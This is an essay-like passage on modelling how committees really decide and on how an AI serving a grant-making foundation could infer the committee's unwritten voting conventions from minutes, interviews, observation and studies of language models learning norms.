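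In their model, the chair proposes a rate, which needs both a majority and the chair's approval to pass. If the committee rejects it, the median member makes a counter-proposal with probability γ (gamma), and otherwise the chair makes a new proposal. This continues until a proposal passes, but each round carries a small risk, later reduced towards zero, that talks break down and the current rate stays. The median member compares the chair's offer with what they could expect from rejecting it, so the chair offers the rate closest to the chair's ideal that the median member will accept. This offer passes in the first round, so an observer never sees the counter-proposal that constrained it.

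When γ is zero, the median never gets to propose, and the chair's proposal is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This is Romer and Rosenthal's model. As γ rises, the median gains power. (One sentence in the paper's description of the voting reverses this, with a higher γ bringing the policy closer to the chair's preference. In the introduction and the formal results, a higher γ favours the median.) Even when γ is 1, the chair can veto a change.

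Suppose the chair wants 3% and the median member wants 2%, and both dislike a rate that is too high about as much as one that is too low. The model then predicts the following.

| Current rate | γ = 0 | γ in a middle range | γ = 1 | Chair decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 4% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 3% |

In the middle range, the committee moves only to the nearer edge of the gap between its two key members. The 2010 consensus model has the same pattern, but here the possibility of a counter-proposal is enough to produce it, without any rule or norm requiring a supermajority.

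Riboni and Ruge-Murcia fitted the model to 274 FOMC meetings between October 1974 and December 2008, leaving out the three years from 1979 when the Federal Reserve targeted bank reserves instead of an interest rate. They used the economic figures that staff had prepared for each meeting, because members didn't have the later revisions. The middle range of γ, which represents what they call a moderately inclusive chair, fitted best. They compared it with a dictator model in which the chair sets the rate alone, but leaves it unchanged if it is already within 0.25 percentage points of the chair's ideal.

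| | Moderately inclusive chair | Dictator | Actual meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, in percentage points | 0.95 | 2.05 | |
| Meetings that left the rate unchanged | 56% | 7% | 53% |
| Changes that reversed the previous meeting's change | 13% | 59% | 3% |
| Akaike criterion (lower is better) | 912 | 1,381 | |

These figures use unemployment to measure the state of the economy, and figures using economic growth give a similar picture. The Akaike criterion combines the likelihood with a small penalty for each quantity the analyst has to estimate, so that a model can't score better just by being more flexible. The inclusive model does much better by all these measures. The paper concludes that no chair can move far from the median view, although the chair can get policies closer to their own ideal than anyone else can. Open resistance to a chair is rare, but in September 1977, under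 Arthur Burns, the committee held several straw polls before approving a final proposal by seven votes to five.

The evidence for shared power is weaker than the table suggests, because the dictator model is easy to outperform. It can explain an unchanged rate only when the chair's ideal rate is within a quarter of a point of the current one, whereas the inclusive model's range can be as wide as needed to fit the data. The estimated range is so wide that it implies the chair and the median member wanted rates about 5.4 percentage points apart at every meeting over the whole period, and about 4.3 points apart for the Greenspan years alone. A committee that usually changes the rate by a quarter or half point is unlikely to have been so divided. The model probably treats every reason for caution as disagreement between these two people. A chair who decided alone but disliked changing the rate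 often would also leave it unchanged at many meetings, but the comparison did not include a model of such a chair.

The results for individual chairs are also less uniform than the paper's text suggests. The paper reports that the inclusive model has the better Akaike score for every chair, but its own figures for Burns, with unemployment as the measure, favour the dictator model (95.5, against 102.0 for the inclusive model, where lower is better). The scores for William Miller, who chaired only 15 of the meetings, are close. The inclusive model still had the smaller typical error for both men.

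*How do central banks make decisions?* (Ruge-Murcia, 2022) compared the inclusive model with the median model on decisions by the Bank of Canada's Governing Council. The model with a moderately inclusive chair again fitted better, and it implies the same pattern of decisions as consensus. The Council does decide by consensus, as the bank itself reports, so the result gives some reassurance that the method can recognise a known procedure.

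Votes and reservations can provide evidence that the chosen rates alone do not. *Voting in Central Banks* (2016) compares three models with the patterns of proposals, votes and decisions at the Bank of England and the FOMC. In all three, members vote between the chair's proposal and the status quo, and their views differ because each has private information. The paper favours a "supermajoritarian" model, in which the chair proposes only what they know a supermajority will accept. This model closely resembles the foundation's six-vote practice.

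### Formal rules and informal bargaining in the EU

*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson and colleagues, reports the largest comparison of candidate procedures, which used 66 legislative proposals by the European Commission. For each disputed issue, experts placed on a scale the outcome that each government, the Commission and the European Parliament wanted, and rated how much each of them cared. The researchers fed this information into competing models and measured each model's error, the distance between the predicted and the actual outcome.

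Procedural models follow the legal rules about who proposes, who amends and how many votes are needed. Bargaining models assume that the real decision comes from negotiation before the vote, and that the rules matter mainly because they give some governments more weight. Mixed models combine the two. *Beyond informal compromise* (Widgrén and Pajala, 2006), for example, describes a stage of seeking compromise under very few formal rules, followed by a stage where the written procedure applies.

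The most accurate was a bargaining model called the compromise model. It predicts a weighted average of the positions, in which each participant's weight is their power multiplied by how much they care about the issue (their salience):

outcome = sum of (power × salience × position) ÷ sum of (power × salience)

Power here is measured with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is based on how often a participant's vote would turn a losing group into a winning one. Under certain assumptions, the weighted average is close to the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over having no deal.

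If the foundation's seven members have equal power and care equally, the compromise model predicts 50, the same as the median. If the member who wants 20 cares three times as much as each of the others, it predicts 390 ÷ 9, or 43.3, which is closer to the past budget of 43 than the prediction of any of the three procedures. But an analyst who chooses the weights after seeing the budget can match almost any figure. The match therefore supports the model only if evidence from outside the decision shows how much the member cared. The EU researchers got their weights from experts and the voting rules.

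Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006), in *Evidence with insight*, the book's concluding chapter, summarise how the models did.

| Model | How the decision comes about | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Everyone gets some concession, in proportion to power and salience | Best |
| Coalition | The same formula, but only among members of a winning coalition | Good, but worse than compromise |
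| Position exchange | Pairs of governments trade concessions on different issues | No better than compromise |
| Challenge | Governments threaten one another | Slightly better than the procedural models |
| Mixed, with a formal procedure as the last step | Exchange or simplification, then the legal rules | High average error |
| Procedural | The legal rules determine the outcome | Worst as a class |

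The simple average of everyone's positions also predicted decisions better than many of the theory-based models. Schneider and colleagues regard this as a problem, since an average predicts a decision without explaining the process that led to it. Before the foundation's AI or anyone else relies on an elaborate model of the committee, that model should at least predict better than the average.

Schneider and colleagues explain the ranking by a norm of unanimity so strong that it "seems to overpower the legal rules". Procedural models treat each decision as a single encounter in which a majority gets as much as it can. But EU governments meet constantly and rarely have the same allies on every issue, which encourages them to exchange favours over time. In the book's position exchange model, when two governments traded concessions, the trade did about twice as much harm as good to the other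 governments. Such trades would make consensus harder to reach, which may be why this model did no better than the compromise model.

These results cover only proposals that reached a decision, and leave out those that the Commission withdrew or that governments were still arguing about. A negotiation that ended in compromise was therefore more likely to enter the data than one that ended in deadlock, which is an important limitation. Sample size also mattered. In a smaller test published in 1994, the challenge model had done as well as the compromise and exchange models or slightly better, but the larger test reversed that result.

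A further dispute concerns errors in the experts' estimates. Junge and König (2007) concluded that researchers who test procedural models should take more care in specifying what the participants wanted. If the estimate of a government's position is wrong by 20 points, a procedural model can identify the wrong government as decisive and miss the outcome badly, while an average of the governments' positions hardly changes. Slapin (2014) went further and argued that the compromise model's advantage might result from measurement error. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, replied that his result depended on an unrealistic assumption. According to their analysis, a true procedural model would still have predicted best despite the errors, so the procedural models' poor predictions count against them.

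Newer data suggest that the procedural models failed partly because they left out the consensus norm. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi built a model that includes both the procedural rules and the norm, and tested it on 364 decisions. In the model, negotiation starts at the Commission's preferred outcome, and each government decides whether to challenge it by suggesting another. The Parliament picks one of the suggestions as the next starting point, and this repeats until nobody challenges. The model's predictions were about as accurate as those of the best bargaining models. So the order of proposals may well matter in the EU, but a model of it would need to keep a majority from stopping as soon as it has enough votes.

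### When discussion makes the voting rule matter less

All these models start from what members want, but committees also exchange information. Two jurors may disagree only because each has noticed something the other missed. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007) models a committee that chooses between two options, where each member has some private information and an option needs a fixed number of votes to win. It proves that if members can talk freely before voting, every threshold from two votes up to one short of unanimity allows exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes. An equilibrium is a pattern of talking and voting in which no member could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

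In the proof, members share their information, the discussion points to one option, and everybody votes for it. If there are seven members and the rule requires four, five or six votes, one person can't change the result by defecting, so nobody has a reason to. But if the rule requires all seven votes, one person can block the decision.

The theorem shows which outcomes are possible under each rule, not which one a committee will reach. It also considers only one defector at a time. At the foundation, the members at 20 and 30 could together stop a budget of 80 under a six-vote rule, but neither could alone. A four-vote rule and a six-vote rule can therefore still lead to different budgets when members organise.

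Goeree and Yariv (2011) tested the effect of discussion in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*. Groups chose between two options, and each participant had a private clue about which was correct. The groups decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, and the researchers varied how far the participants' interests conflicted. Without discussion, the voting rules led to significantly different decisions, in the direction theory predicts. When participants could exchange messages first, the differences between the rules shrank considerably and the decisions improved. Participants usually shared their clues honestly and with the whole group, and their messages were a good guide to the group's choice.

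An extended deliberation might have a similar effect at the foundation if the members disagree about how much damage the flood did. Thresholds of four and six votes would then often lead to the same budget, so a mistake about the threshold would matter little, and past decisions would be weak evidence of which threshold the committee uses. But the seven figures from 20 to 80 are what members still want after discussion ends. They disagree about how much to spend given the same facts, and the experiment provides no reason to expect more talk to change that.

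### When a good fit misleads

The work on the Federal Reserve shows that different procedures can fit the same record. The 2010 consensus model and the 2020 model with a moderately inclusive chair produce the same pattern of interest rates, the first because a change requires a supermajority and the second because the median member might make a counter-proposal. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia also show that a chair who wants higher rates than the median and allows few counter-proposals is indistinguishable from a chair who wants lower rates and allows many. In the best-fitting version of the model, the predictions don't depend on the exact value of γ. The data show only that γ lies between two limits, and they don't determine those limits either.

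If both procedures predict the same budget for the flood, the AI can use either without knowing which is right. But their predictions may differ when circumstances change, such as when the committee gets a new chair. In the 2010 model, all members have equal power, so replacing the chair makes no difference if the committee's overall mix of opinions stays the same. In the 2020 model, the chair's preference is one end of the range in which the rate can't move, so a new chair can change the outcome.

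Much of this ambiguity arises because the researchers had to infer what members wanted from the same decisions they were trying to explain. At the foundation, where the members' figures are known, the two explanations lead to different budgets. Bargaining between a chair at 80 and a median member at 50 can't end below 50, while a need for six votes leads to 40. If the figures were unknown, an analyst could make a past budget of 43 fit open amendment perfectly by supposing that the median member had wanted 43.

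An AI should therefore get the members' preferences from sources such as the drafts and emails they sent before each meeting, rather than from the final decisions. Votes are a poor substitute, because members often cast them strategically. The AI can also fit each model to the older decisions and see how well it predicts the newer ones. A model that matched the older decisions only because it had many adjustable quantities will usually do worse on the newer ones.

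Passing this check doesn't show that anyone feels bound. A chair might stop at 40 out of conviction, or only because they need the member at 30 for an unrelated vote next month. The minutes would record the same budgets in both cases, and the consensus model would fit them equally well.

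## Learning conventions that no document records

To find out whether the chair feels bound by a practice, the AI can draw on what members do, transcripts of what they said, their answers to questions, or its own observation of their meetings.

Suppose the AI suspects that the committee follows a stricter practice than the six-vote convention and holds no vote while a member objects. If that practice binds the chair, a single objection keeps the flood budget at 20 instead of the 80 the bylaws allow.

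### Shared norms, personal desires

A visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees one diner carry a tray across the room can't tell whether the diner enjoys tidying up or feels obliged to. If ten diners do it, an obligation becomes much more likely, because tastes differ from person to person while an obligation applies to everyone in the room. Tan and Ong (2019) built a model on this assumption in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, where "norm" means something close to a convention.

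An observer starts with some belief that the norm exists and revises it after each action using Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the action if the norm exists ÷ probability of the action if it does not)

Tan and Ong tested the model on 200 Americans, who read two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. The other story is about littering in the street. Some participants estimated how people would act with and without a norm, which supplied the model's probabilities. Others judged how likely the norm was after seeing what the characters did, and Tan and Ong compared those judgements with the model's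 predictions.

Participants' belief in the tray norm fell when Bailey left the tray and rose again if Casey spoke up, as the model predicts. In the full model, a norm affects both what people want and what they do. The full model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgements at 0.94 in the tray story and 0.93 in the litter story. For a version without desires, the correlations were only 0.38 and 0.46. A version without norms matched the full model in the tray story but had a correlation of only 0.77 in the litter story, so on this measure only the litter results show that the model needs norms as well as desires. Many participants were sure of the norm before they saw anyone act, which made it harder to detect whether they learned from seeing someone comply.

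### Six meetings with an objector

The foundation's AI can make the same calculation for "no vote while a member objects". Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.2 that the norm exists, or odds of 0.25. It expects a chair facing an objector to call a vote with probability 0.05 under the norm and 0.6 without it. Each time the chair holds back, the odds rise by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.4, or 2.375. If the chair does call a vote, the AI also considers whether members rebuke the chair, which it expects with probability 0.7 under the norm and 0.05 without it.

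| What the AI sees | Factor | Odds afterwards | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| One meeting with an objector and no vote | 2.375 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Five such meetings in all | 2.375⁵ = 75.6 | 18.9 | 0.95 |
| At the sixth, the chair calls a vote over an objection | 0.05 ÷ 0.6 = 0.083 | 1.57 | 0.61 |
| Members then rebuke the chair | 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 | 22.0 | 0.96 |
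| Or nobody rebukes the chair | 0.3 ÷ 0.95 = 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

When a breach is followed by a rebuke, the AI becomes slightly more confident in the norm. The general reason, according to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), is that a sanction shows everyone who sees it or later hears about it what the group considers normative. A member's story about colleagues scolding a chair years ago is therefore also evidence, although the AI should allow for faulty memory.

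Secretaries don't always record rebukes in the minutes. If the secretary records only half of them, finding none there lowers the probability only to 0.51 instead of 0.33.

The result also depends a lot on the chair's attitude to contested votes. If this chair dislikes them, and would call one over an objection only 20% of the time even without the norm, five quiet meetings raise the probability that the norm exists from 0.2 to only 0.37. Evidence from several chairs is stronger because they are unlikely to all have the same attitude. Suppose that, without the norm, half of all chairs would call a vote 30% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, which still averages 60%. Five quiet meetings then raise the probability to 0.95 if each had a different chair, but only to 0.70 if all five had the same chair, who may be one of those who call a vote only 30% of the time.

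### Many norms at once

A committee follows many conventions, and an AI doesn't know in advance which ones to look for. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) extends the approach to whole sets of norms. It simulates a small world in which agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. The norms include duties, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted, and prohibitions, such as a ban on entering an apple patch in someone else's territory.

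A newcomer who knows what the other agents want can work out how each of them would act under a given set of norms, treating the actions that serve an agent best as the most likely. This provides the probabilities that the foundation's AI had to guess. The newcomer then updates its beliefs:

new P(N) ∝ P(others' actions | N) × old P(N)

Here N is a complete set of norms, and ∝ means that the newcomer rescales the results so that the probabilities of all possible sets add up to one. The newcomer assumes that everyone else already knows the norms, so it doesn't have to infer what each agent believes about them.

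Oldenburg and Tan used 68 candidate norms, which can form about 300 billion billion sets, far too many to check. Their newcomer therefore updates its belief in each norm separately, using the probability of the others' actions if that norm were the only one in force. This approximation makes the calculation feasible, but it lets the same evidence count fully toward several norms.

For example, suppose the committee was also discussing an item for the first time at each of the five quiet meetings at the foundation. The AI also suspects a norm of "no vote on a new item", with the same prior of 0.2 and the same effect on the chair. If the AI treats the two norms separately, it assigns each a probability of 0.95. If it considers them together, the probability that at least one exists is 0.98, but the probability of each is only 0.54, since either would explain the record. A meeting where someone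 objects to an item on its second discussion would help distinguish them.

In Oldenburg and Tan's main experiment, the newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. With five norms in force, it found 83% of them, meaning it gave each a probability of at least 0.95. Earlier methods that learn from punishment without planning ahead needed millions of steps. Longer watching turned up more real norms but even more false ones. A quarter of the way through, the newcomer had found only 25% of the real norms, and the share of its accepted norms that were real fell from 47% at that point to 32% at the end.

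Some of the false norms were overlapping versions of others. Others came from things that never happened. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, nobody moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving then was forbidden. Similarly, a committee whose meetings always end by eight might seem to have a rule against voting after nine.

The newcomer also had trouble learning a real duty. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaner in apples but had to run after the cleaner to do it, and after 300 steps the newcomer gave this duty an average probability of only 0.4. Similarly, the foundation's treasurer may have a duty to circulate figures a week before each meeting but manage it only half the time. An AI that looks only at when the figures went out will probably miss that duty, even if members complain whenever they are late. The experiments included no such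 complaints, although Oldenburg and Tan point out that sanctions can be evidence of a norm as well as a reason to follow it.

In another experiment, inexperienced agents gradually replaced the old ones. The group kept its prohibitions even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but it forgot its duties even when they lived for 600. One reason was that newcomers could learn a role's duties only from the few agents who held that role. The foundation has one chair at a time, so a chair's duties to the other members are likewise hard to learn by watching. When three agents started with no norms, they converged on shared ones, many of which served no purpose. Simulated committee members who learned from one another in this way could develop customs that the real committee has never had.

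Real conventions also change. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys ways to detect norms, including some that adjust to drifting norms without starting over. The foundation calculation gives a meeting from fifteen years ago the same weight as last month's, which is a mistake if most members have been replaced since.

### Reading transcripts with a language model

Oldenburg and Tan had to specify the possible norms before their newcomer could learn any. A language model can propose conventions in plain words after reading a transcript, and it can interpret evidence that nobody has coded, such as a sarcastic remark. However, the model needs a fuller record than most minutes provide.

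*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested this ability with 38 invented group chats. In each chat, the other participants follow an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy, and the model writes the next message. A model passed a chat if at least two of its three attempts followed the norm. Eight models passed 33.2% of the chats on average. When the prompt mentioned that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, the average rose to 46.1%. Claude Fable 5 improved from 47.4% to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.8% to 84.2%, but GPT-5.5 barely changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

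The scores probably understate how well models would do in an average group, because Winiarek and colleagues rejected any chat where a Gemini model followed the norm without having seen it in action. Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement should also be treated with some caution, since a version of the same model judged the replies. Still, the gains suggest that an AI should give its language model the foundation's transcripts and explicitly tell it to look for conventions.

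*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) places a model in chats that continue after its first message. The other participants, also played by a language model, react if it breaks their norm. Across 6,000 episodes, the models backed down after 80.4% of direct rebukes but only 61.4% of mocking ones. A model may therefore find it harder to recognise corrections in a committee whose members make them with dry humour. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer later mistakes the more often they had seen others follow the norm before their first mistake. Four weaker models showed no such effect.

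*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 norms so arbitrary that they were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or post office, with a task such as ordering and then leaving. A hidden norm might determine which door to use or what shape the queue should take, and a red cross briefly marks anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps of practice, the model has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5 did so in 55.3% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. People scored 88%, but that figure uses the best performance on each norm.

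The models learned most from their own breaches, less from other agents' breaches and almost nothing from seeing others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule against moving within six squares of a member of another group. It kept the rule while other agents made 173 such moves without penalty, and dropped it only after it was penalized itself. This is a serious weakness in a model that reads minutes, because minutes mostly record compliance and never contain the model's own mistakes.

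The AI could compensate by using a separate program for the updating. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could judge whether behaviour complies with a norm, or supply the starting probabilities. At the foundation, a language model could propose conventions and label each meeting as compliance, breach or irrelevant, and the program could then apply Bayes' rule. If an unpunished breach is ten times as likely without the norm as with it, three such breaches reduce the probability that the norm exists from 0.95 to about 0.02.

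Language models can also confuse a group's norms with the habits of individual members. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer among models debating exam questions. The other models shared their reasoning only with those that followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. A newcomer that had only a memory of earlier debates rarely followed the rule. It did much better when an added component edited its messages to fit the group, though results varied widely with the model and the kind of rule.

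But when individual members also had quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those too, and the versions of the newcomer that followed the rule best tended to copy the most. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded quirks, such as writing a sonnet before each answer. The newcomer kept copying the quirks, even though this left little room for the answer. With the strongest model, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

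Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit that nobody enforced. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the norm. But they tried this only with eight norms that the model had already solved perfectly. If one foundation member always begins by thanking the staff, the AI can check whether anyone minds when other members don't.

### The typical committee's manners

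A language model is trained on descriptions of many committees, and when the foundation has few records of its own, the model may describe a typical committee instead. This amounts to a bad prior in the Bayesian calculation. Suppose a model assigns such a high probability to committees voting once discussion runs out that it gives "no vote while a member objects" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.2. The same five quiet meetings then raise that probability only to 0.43.

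Jacniacki and Bilski tested models on opposite norms to find their default manners. Models complied 99.3% of the time when a group's norm was to address people informally, but only 64.3% when it was to address them formally. The default seems to depend on the setting. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), which analyses over 600 workplace emails, found that models write mostly formal and empathetic messages, whereas people's emails vary more.

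Models can also make groups look too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) asked four models how acceptable people in 90 societies would find 150 everyday situations, and compared the answers with a survey of more than 25,000 people. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. When the prompt named no society, three of the four gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States.

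Eriksson and colleagues also mention a study of American norms in which models did better than most human participants. Models may therefore be very accurate about typical manners and still miss how a particular group departs from them. Committees don't differ from one another in the same ways that societies do, but the foundation's AI still has to detect such departures.

The model may not reliably follow a convention just because it has been told about it. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports that models followed a stated cultural norm at least 93% of the time when it matched their default answer, but only 61 to 77% of the time when it didn't. Naming the country as well raised the lower figures to around 90%. The foundation's AI may therefore get better results if it also tells the model whose convention it is and where it came from.

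A model's default advice can differ from a group's own standards in substance as well as tone. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares models with an online advice forum where popular comments identify abuse and tell the person to leave. The models tend to omit the advice to leave. A similarly cautious model might predict that the foundation's members would commission a review of the flood damage when they would simply pay.

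A designer can check for this bias by giving the model two edited versions of the same minutes, one in which the chair waits for objectors and one in which the chair calls a vote anyway. If the model describes both committees similarly, its descriptions are based on what committees typically do.

### Asking members about cases

Members know things about their committee that no transcript contains, but they may find them hard to explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes how experts often have the same difficulty, and proposes that a language model learn what they know from their decisions and write it down. Similarly, an AI could draft a description of the foundation's practice from past meetings and ask members to correct it, which is easier for them than describing it from scratch.

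Comparing cases can also help uncover conventions. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) discusses the repertory grid, a method based on the psychologist George Kelly's work, in which people contrast selected examples instead of using categories chosen for them. An interviewer could ask a foundation member how a past meeting where the chair called a vote differed from two where the chair waited. The member might answer that the item was urgent, revealing an exception they would not have thought to mention.

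Other interviewers ask for stories. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) draws on interviews with 36 people about implicit rules for sharing an AI account. Researchers asked for stories about their own experiences instead of asking directly about informal coordination. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compares chat interviews led by AI and by humans, using a guide in which students describe a time they needed help and received it, and a time they needed help but didn't ask. Foundation members could similarly describe a time they objected and a time they wanted to but kept quiet, which the minutes would not show.

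Hypothetical cases can cover situations that have never come up. The AI could ask each member privately what the chair would do if one person still objected after an hour, how the others would react to a vote, and whether they would be right to complain. It could then change one detail at a time, such as the number of objectors, the urgency of the decision or the amount of money. Seven members answering eight such cases would give 56 answers, far more than the foundation's meetings could provide in a year.

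The AI can weigh these answers as it weighs other evidence. Suppose the probability that a member says colleagues would rebuke the chair is 0.8 if the norm exists and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the norm's probability is 0.33 after an unpunished breach, one such answer raises it to 0.67 and three raise it to 0.97. The last figure holds only if the three answers are independent. Members who have all heard the same story about the founding chair may give the same answer even if nobody would rebuke the chair today.

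Members can also misjudge one another, as European governments did over the veto in 1974. If members predict a rebuke for breaking a convention, but the minutes show three unpunished breaches, the AI should ask about those meetings before trusting the prediction.

### Sitting in on meetings

With the members' consent, an AI could attend meetings and notice things a secretary leaves out, such as a long pause before someone agrees or an irritated reply to the chair. Such details matter because many sanctions are quiet. Wynn and colleagues mention silence, avoidance and withdrawal of cooperation, none of which shows the offender which rule they broke. A foundation chair who forces a vote may hear no complaint, then find that nobody volunteers for the next working group.

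Learning conventions by attending meetings is slow. The foundation meets monthly, so if the chair faces an objector at one meeting in three, it takes 15 months to observe five informative meetings. An AI that keeps a permanent record could also discourage open disagreement, as the prospect of published transcripts seems to have done at the Federal Reserve. Members might have their frank discussion before the AI joins.

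Li and colleagues found that models learn most from their own breaches, so an AI might learn a committee's conventions faster by acting as its clerk. It could ask whether to record a vote now, and the reply "not while she still objects" would be stronger evidence of a convention than another uneventful meeting. It should only suggest a step and wait for an answer, because a deliberate breach could lose it the members' goodwill. The members' reactions could still mislead it, since they may forgive a new clerk for something they would resent from the chair, or rebuke the AI merely for interrupting.

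### What stays hidden

Some practices leave little evidence for any of these methods to find. If the chair has never wanted to call a vote over an objection, nobody has had a reason to break a norm against doing so, or to rebuke a breach. A quiet meeting is then about equally likely with or without the norm, so the probability that the norm exists will stay near 0.2 however many quiet meetings there are.

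Asking members about a convention is most useful when no one has broken it, because there is little other evidence. But members have to predict reactions they have never had, and may instead describe how a good committee ought to behave. The AI can ask about similar events that did happen, such as a time when the chair cut a discussion short, but it should remain fairly uncertain until someone breaks the convention.

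Private bargains are harder to uncover. If the chair has promised the member at 30 a favour in return for supporting a budget of 60, the other five members may know nothing about it, so their honest answers won't help. The two who know have reasons to keep quiet. One of them may talk in a confidential interview, but the AI may then be unable to use the answer without revealing it. If the AI pays 60 instead of the usual 40, the other members can work out that someone made a deal.

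Members may also deny a practice they know well. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that members trade votes. It expects a member who is asked about this to admit it 10% of the time if they do trade votes, and to say "yes" by misunderstanding the question 2% of the time if they don't. One admission raises the probability to 83%, but one denial lowers it only to 48%. Seven independent denials lower it only to 36%.

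Survey researchers sometimes protect people who answer sensitive questions by making some of the answers random. Each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. The coin's effect averages out in a large survey, but a committee of seven is too small for that. If the AI uses this method to ask the members whether they trade votes, it should expect an average of 3.5 yeses if none do and 4.5 if two do. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

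Indirect questions may work better, such as what a new member would need to know to get a grant approved. Some questions will still have no answer. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* proposes a method that keeps unresolved questions alongside the judgements it records. The foundation's AI could do the same, for example by noting that the member at 30 has twice dropped an objection after a phone call with the chair and that neither has explained why.

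## Choosing which practices to hold fixed

Even with good evidence that the chair waits for six votes, the foundation's AI may still not know whether to spend money as if the chair had waited, and the flood budget depends on the answer.

Suppose the bylaws let any member propose a relief budget and let four votes pass it, but in practice only the chair proposes one and never calls a vote without six supporters. The AI could apply the written rules alone, follow current practice, work out which procedure the members would endorse on reflection, or combine parts of these.

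| What the simulation holds fixed | Flood budget |
|---|---|
| The written rules alone | 50 |
| Current practice | 40 |
| The procedure members would endorse on reflection | 40 or 50, depending on how they choose it |
| A mixture of the written right to propose and the unwritten need for six votes | 30 to 40, depending on who proposes first |

### The written rules alone

The written rules have an authority that custom lacks because they are the only procedure the members have formally adopted. They also give each member one vote and the same right to propose a budget, whether that person founded the committee or joined last month. A grantee or an auditor can check the AI's decision against the bylaws, and nobody can change the bylaws just by behaving differently for a few years.

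But these members have never set a relief budget by open amendment and a bare majority, so a prediction of 50 would describe a committee that never existed. The AI has to predict how the members would behave, and the bylaws only set limits on that. They also leave out much of what a simulation needs, such as who speaks first and how long the chair lets a discussion run. A language model will probably fill those gaps with the habits of a typical committee, so the simulation would still contain unwritten practices, taken from other committees.

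### Current practice

The members wrote the AI's instructions while following the six-vote convention. The member at 30 may have accepted loose wording about relief because the chair would need that member's support for any large increase. If the AI fills the gap by simple majority, the member loses a protection they were counting on when they agreed to the instructions. Members also plan around the convention. For example, they spend less effort recruiting allies if they know that no one will force a vote with only four votes.

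Following current practice also means preserving whatever is unfair in it. Perhaps only the chair makes proposals because the founding chair used to talk over anyone else who tried, and two newer members resent this but have never said so. At a real meeting, a member can end that custom by raising a point of order. A simulation that holds it fixed would make it stronger than it has ever been in the committee, because nobody can challenge it and the AI may apply it to dozens of gaps a year.

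The designer could give the simulated members the right to raise a point of order. That helps only if the AI can predict when they would use it, and ten years of minutes with no recorded points of order offer little evidence.

### What the members would endorse on reflection

It seems odd for the AI to combine the opinions that members would hold after careful thought with a procedure they have never thought about. On reflection, they might end the chair's monopoly on proposals but keep the search for broad agreement. That would remove the unfair part of current practice without going back to written rules that nobody follows.

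Members need a procedure to choose a procedure, and their choice can depend on which one they use. Suppose the seven members care only about the flood budget, which would be 40 under current practice and 50 under the bylaws. The four members who want 50, 60, 70 and 80 prefer the bylaws, and the other three prefer current practice. If the committee decides under the bylaws, four votes are enough, so it switches to the bylaws. If it decides under current practice, any change takes six votes, so it keeps current practice.

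The AI can reduce this problem by asking which procedure members would want for all their future decisions. A member who wants to spend little on floods may want to spend a lot on scholarships next year, and so has a reason to consider how a voting threshold would affect them in both cases. But members who nearly always want larger budgets will still favour a lower threshold. The AI also can't test its answer against past decisions, because the committee has never used the procedure. It would do better to describe the practice to the real members and ask which procedure they want. If they respond by adopting a rule, the AI can read that rule instead of inferring what they would want.

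### Mixtures

Holding a mixture of written rules and unwritten conventions fixed can protect the members' equal rights without assuming that the committee works by bare majorities. For example, the foundation's AI could keep every member's written right to propose a budget and the unwritten need for six votes.

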